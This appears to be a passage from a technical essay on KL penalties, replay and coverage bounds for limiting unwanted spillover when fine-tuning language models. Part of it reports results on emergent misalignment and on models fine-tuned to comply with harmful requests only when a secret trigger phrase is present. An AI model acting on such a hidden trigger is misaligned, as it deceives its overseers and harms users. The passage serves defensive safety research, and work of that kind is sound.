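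This only partly tests the reader's argument, because Kaczér and colleagues never applied a KL penalty to the same general prompts. Zhao and colleagues compared a forward KL penalty with replaying the original model's answers, using the reference system prompt for both. Both methods reduced the spread of the trained behaviour to other system prompts while largely preserving it under the training prompt. Answers sampled from the original model are therefore a reasonable substitute for a KL penalty if there are enough of them.

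A penalty or added data protects a model only while training includes it. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model trained with a KL penalty to be harmful in one domain becomes broadly misaligned after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues say this happens because the broad solution is more stable and needs a smaller parameter update than the narrow one.

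### Penalties that vary with risk

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid the cost of a uniform penalty. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, keep the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data but adjust its weight for each batch. A risk score $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the KL term to

$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s,$$

and the training loss gets a weight of $1-\beta$. The score comes either from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers, or from another language model that judges the answers. In principle, arithmetic with redefined operators would get a low score and a light penalty, so the model could learn it.

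After ordinary fine-tuning of five models on 300 harmful requests and answers, about 97% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. A method with fixed regularisation cut this to between 4.3% and 14%, and the adaptive penalty cut it to between 1.7% and 9.1%. The adaptive penalty's advantage was larger when the training data taught a model to comply only if the request contained a secret phrase. With the phrase present, Llama 3.1 8B complied 91.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with the fixed method and 3.7% with the adaptive one.

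When every training example is harmful, though, the model should ideally learn almost nothing, and a strong uniform penalty achieves that too. Emergent misalignment would be a harder case. The classifier scores the prompt, and the prompts in emergent misalignment datasets are innocent questions about health or law, so it would probably assign them a low risk. The judge scores the answers, so it has a better chance of detecting the harm, but the medical, legal and security datasets were filtered to remove obviously harmful answers. Goel and colleagues tested only whether models comply with harmful requests.

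Other methods restrict the penalty to certain tokens or internal features. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a weighted KL penalty to safety-related tokens and only the training loss to the rest of the answer. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in internal features linked to misalignment, but only changes in the harmful direction. It measures these changes on the task data, so it needs no separate prompts, but the developer has to know which features matter. Selectivity may be important here, because Kaczér and colleagues found that penalising all changes to activations on the task data had almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any weight they tried.

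*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) again uses separate safety data, but limits how many examples may get worse instead of limiting the average. The model's loss on the safe answer may rise by more than 0.1 from the start of fine-tuning on at most 5% of examples. Training follows the ordinary gradient when that keeps the model within this limit, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to stay within it.

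Counting examples isn't differentiable, so the method uses a smooth enough substitute, the average of $\max(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0)$. With these settings the expression simplifies to $\max(10\Delta,\,0)$, so the condition becomes

$$\text{average of } \max(\Delta,0) \le 0.005.$$

In practice, the method still limits an average. Unlike the usual method, it doesn't let improvements on some examples cancel deterioration on others, and its limit is strict enough to guarantee the 5% figure on the safety data.

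The researchers tested the constraint on fine-tuning data that was half harmful. When the task was school mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 35.0% of test prompts before fine-tuning and 63.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the constraint, it gave harmful answers to 36.0%, but its accuracy on the mathematics reached only 26.7%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A method that adjusts training with a KL-based gradient on safety data fell in between, with 49.5% harmful answers and 54.2% accuracy.

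The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of prompts. Before these tests, the researchers had trained each model on safe answers and used the result as the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the harmful rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. The constrained models stayed close to the reference's rate, between 77.6% and 79.4%.

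## Must the constraint cover the full pretraining data?

A KL constraint doesn't have to cover the full pretraining data. A developer might still want it to, because that data is the broadest record of the abilities they are trying to protect. But the developer chooses what text to measure KL on, and KL is as well defined on a thousand prompts as on a trillion tokens. In most experiments, constraining KL on a small sample of general text has kept a model's average performance close to its original level. Neither a sample nor the full pretraining data can guarantee the model's behaviour on every prompt, because users also send prompts unlike anything in either.

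### Why developers use a sample

The most obvious reason not to cover the full pretraining data is the computation required. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and running it on them takes about $2ND$, according to the standard estimates used in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025). A KL penalty needs both, because the developer trains the policy on the text and also runs the base model on it. One pass over the whole pretraining set would therefore take about $8ND$ operations, a third more than one pass of pretraining. For comparison, the RL stage of the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

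Many developers also don't have the pretraining data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies that release a model's parameters almost never release its training text, for commercial, licensing and privacy reasons.

A sample may be enough because pretraining data is redundant. Thousands of documents share the same grammar, facts and styles, and the model handles them with the same parameters, so keeping its predictions steady on some documents should keep them roughly steady on the rest. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from experiments in which small samples worked, such as CrispEdit, where 100 Wikipedia texts were enough.

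A tight constraint on every prompt would also prevent the intended change. If the limit were zero everywhere, the policy would have to equal the base model. Even a moderate KL penalty on the task's own prompts kept a model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators. Pretraining data contains insults, false claims and insecure code, and a KL term on those documents keeps the policy close to how the base model continues them, which may be the behavior the developer wants to change.

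### The coverage ratio

The price of partial coverage depends on how the measured prompts differ from the prompts in use. Sort prompts into kinds, for example by language or topic. Let $u_i$ be the share of kind $i$ in use, $d_i$ its share in the measured distribution, and $K_i$ the policy's average KL on prompts of that kind. The coverage ratio is the largest value of $u_i/d_i$, written $C$. Then

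$$\sum_i u_i K_i = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{d_i}\,d_i K_i \;\le\; C\sum_i d_i K_i.$$

The left side is the average KL in use, and the sum on the right is the measured KL. The inequality holds because no $K_i$ can be negative, so the average KL in use is at most the coverage ratio times the measured KL. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the ratio can't be below 1, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions match.

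Suppose questions in some language make up 5% of use but only 0.01% of the measured prompts, a ratio of $0.05/0.0001 = 500$. If the measured KL is 0.02 nats, the average KL in use can be as high as $500 \times 0.02 = 10$ nats. This happens when the policy matches the base model on everything except that language, where the KL averages $0.02/0.0001 = 200$ nats. The constraint then places no practical limit on the policy's answers in that language.

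If the developer raises the language's share of the measured prompts to 1%, the ratio falls to 5. With the same measured KL, the KL in use is then at most 0.1 nats on average, and at most 2 nats on prompts in that language. If the language is absent from the measured distribution, $d_i$ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the KL in use.

A developer can limit the ratio without matching the two distributions. If a tenth of the measured prompts are a faithful sample of real use, every kind of prompt has at least a tenth of its share in real use, so the ratio can't exceed 10, whatever the other nine tenths contain. Using the full pretraining data doesn't guarantee such a limit. If chat-style prompts made up one in a million pretraining documents but nearly all real use, the ratio would be close to a million.

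The bound assumes that prompts of each kind are similar in both distributions. If the measured "medical questions" are all about diet and users also ask about overdoses, overdose questions are a separate kind, and their ratio is infinite because none were measured. The bound also uses the KL over the distribution the developer samples from. After training on a fixed sample, the KL on those texts may be lower than on fresh ones.

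### Mixing in 1% of pretraining data

Replay means mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and training on it in the ordinary way. Bethune and colleagues at Apple used 1,500 fine-tuning runs to test how much replay a model needs. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text, then fine-tuned each on twelve domains, including scientific papers, emails, computer code and legal documents. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. In each run, they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from the new domain and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text.

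For each domain, they fitted the law

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $L_0$ and $L$ are the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other letters are constants for the domain. Forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data and shrinks with model size. Replaying pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as multiplying $N$ by $1+Bp$.

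The table applies the published constants to the smallest model, fine-tuned on 30 million tokens. The results are approximate because the constants are rounded.

| Fine-tuning domain | $B$ | Rise in pretraining loss, no replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Scientific papers | 544 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Replay helped most where the new domain was least like the pretraining text. About 0.05 of each remaining rise in loss comes from $E$, which doesn't depend on replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute this part to the fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, so continuing to train on pretraining text alone would also have raised the loss a little.

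The law's average error was 0.49% of the loss. When the researchers fitted it only to models of up to 334 million parameters and at most 3 million fine-tuning tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of larger models on larger datasets to within 0.83%. (Most of that loss was already there before fine-tuning, so these percentages make the fit look better than it is for forgetting alone.)

One percent of a short run is very little text. In one example, the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had trained on about 600,000 replayed pretraining tokens. The batch size shows that this was one of the two smallest models, so they made up at most about 0.012% of its pretraining data. However, these tokens were all different. When the researchers restricted the smallest model to a fixed pool of as few as 32,000 tokens, long runs repeated the pool many times. The model overfitted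 to it, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

Replay can also help with the new task. Bethune and colleagues found that a little pretraining text sometimes lowered the loss on the new domain, especially when fine-tuning data was scarce. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the best share of replay was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much task data for instruction-following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

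### Why average loss says little about rare behaviour

The 1% result is about average loss on web text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a rare kind of text, and fine-tuning severely damages the model on that text, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average rises by 0.00005, about a thousandth of the $E$ that Bethune and colleagues treat as a side effect of the learning rate. The 600,000 replayed tokens would include about six of that kind, far too few to preserve much.

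Loss can also miss changes that KL would detect, because increases on some texts can cancel decreases on others. KL divergences can't cancel because they are never negative. Like the survey of public models, loss measures how a model predicts documents, not how it answers users.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, the KL penalty on customers' prompts didn't stop scores on public benchmarks from falling. The team therefore added a replay term, $\gamma$ times the average log-probability of documents from GPT-3's pretraining data, with $\gamma = 27.8$. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter model with a few worked examples in the prompt.

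| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RL without replay | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair was less complete without worked examples. DROP rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

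*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports an attempt to recover the lost performance with KL alone. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team removed the replay term, measured KL from GPT-3 itself, and raised the KL coefficient to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With replay, a replay coefficient of 20 or more restored performance on both benchmarks. The paper concludes that the pretraining distribution is critical for keeping the original abilities. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that replay works better than a KL penalty on the same text, because the KL penalty used customers' prompts and the replay term used pretraining text.

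InstructGPT used much more replay than Apple's 1%, with eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, or about two million in all. This doubled the training time. With four per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Thirty-two per episode gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but took several times as long. The demonstration stage before RL also included 10% pretraining data. Even with this replay, the small model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's when it was trained for twice as long. The KL penalty was still useful alongside replay, since human ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

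Replay also undid some of RL's improvements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time. RL without replay raised this to 55%, but RL with replay gave 30%. In the largest model, replay lowered the score only from 76% to 71%. Protecting pretraining behaviour in general also protects the behaviour that fine-tuning was supposed to change.

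### Replay and a KL term on the same text

Replay trains the policy $\pi$ to match the distribution $q$ of the replayed text, since the average replay loss is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant. A KL term on the same text instead trains the policy to match the base model's predictions.

Suppose that after a certain opening, the pretraining text continues with "yes" 90% of the time, but the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Replay pulls the policy towards 0.9, and a policy that reached 0.9 would have a KL divergence of 0.12 nats from the base model. A KL term instead holds the policy at 0.7, preserving the base model's behaviour, including its errors, uncertainty and tendencies. Replay preserves, and may improve, the policy's ability to predict the text, which may be why InstructGPT with replay did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

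Replay trains the model to predict the replayed text, while a KL term trains it to match the base model's predictions on that text. These targets coincide when the base model wrote the text, but can differ greatly when the text comes from elsewhere. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measuring forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so the paper used text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. A KL term on this text almost eliminated forgetting, while replay of the same text caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that replay made the model learn a new distribution as well as the new task.

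A KL term worked as well on text that Llama wrote itself as on OLMo's text. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama produced a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. In a separate experiment with a 205-million-parameter model and its real pretraining data, replay was only slightly worse than KL, so the source of the text matters much more for replay than for KL.

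*Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) uses the same idea, training on unprompted samples from the original model with an ordinary pretraining loss. One of its models, trained to reason at length, often wrote "Wait" in these samples. Self-generated text can therefore include habits learned after pretraining that web pages lack. But Riemer and colleagues found that their models' samples weren't diverse enough to help much. A model will also seldom write unprompted about subjects that were rare in its training.

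*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old and a new behaviour with adjustable weights. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's weight to zero, even though the model can represent both. Each update moves the weight towards the share of new examples that look like the old behaviour, which is tiny if the two behaviours are far apart. Adding old examples to the training data prevents this, as does minimising reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour. The model has no prompts, so making one behaviour more likely makes the other less likely. A language model can keep the behaviours separate when their prompts differ, so it may need less protection against forgetting.

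Research recipes from 2025 and 2026 use far more than 1% replay, and some add a KL term. They don't show what large developers do in production. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) calls replay a standard method and replaces 10% to 30% of the fine-tuning tokens with web text. Riemer and colleagues added at least one web example per fine-tuning example. They trained small adapters on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples for each of five writing tasks. They applied the KL term to the task data, so replay and the KL term act on different text. In the table, forgetting is the average fall in score on six general benchmarks, and learning is the average gain in similarity to the reference answers.

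| Web examples per task example | KL coefficient | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Replay removed about two thirds of the forgetting and barely reduced learning. Using seven web examples instead of one lowered forgetting only from 5.4 to 4.9 points, which suggests that more of the same text adds little. The strongest KL term removed all the forgetting but also prevented most of the learning. A light KL term combined with replay worked best for a developer who wants to keep the full gain on the task. Small amounts of replay helped less here than in Apple's results, perhaps because the web text was a substitute for the original pretraining data, or because the models could lose many abilities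 besides predicting web pages.

Protection can also fail because the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter and then taught it Spanish. With a strong KL term on English text, it couldn't learn Spanish well, and with a weak one, it forgot English. The same model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without forgetting English. Applying the KL term to more of the pretraining data wouldn't help a model with no spare capacity, since it would only rule out more of the possible changes.

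### Choosing and auditing a sample

The coverage bound is a reason to base the measured distribution on expected use. A developer can list the kinds of prompts that users will send, estimate their shares and check that none is much rarer in the measured distribution than in use. If the measured KL is $\varepsilon$, a kind with share $d_i$ of the measured distribution can have an average KL of at most $\varepsilon/d_i$. At a measured KL of 0.02 nats, a kind therefore needs a share of at least 2% to guarantee that its average KL is at most 1 nat, and at most 50 kinds can have that share. A developer with more kinds to protect has to lower the overall budget or set a separate limit for each kind, so that the guarantee no longer depends on its share.

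Dangerous requests may be rare in use, but changes in the answers to them matter a great deal, so they should make up a larger share of the constraint's prompts than of real use. Prompts close to the fine-tuning task need good coverage because spillover there is hardest to prevent. Prompts on which the developer wants new behaviour should have a looser limit or none. For a chat model, the constraint needs chat prompts with realistic system instructions, which pretraining documents can't replace.

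The developer should run the audit on prompts that were not used in training, since a model can overfit to a small replay sample, as it did in the Apple study. The developer should also report the KL separately for each kind of prompt. A random sample would contain few prompts of the rare kinds, so it is better to collect or write several hundred of each important kind. Dividing a kind further, for instance by language or conversation length, can reveal a change that the average hides.

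The mix of prompts also changes after release. If a kind of prompt grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, its ratio rises fivefold even though the model hasn't changed. Developers who keep logs can recompute the ratios from time to time. If they have also kept the base model, they can measure KL on any kind of prompt that the original sample lacked.
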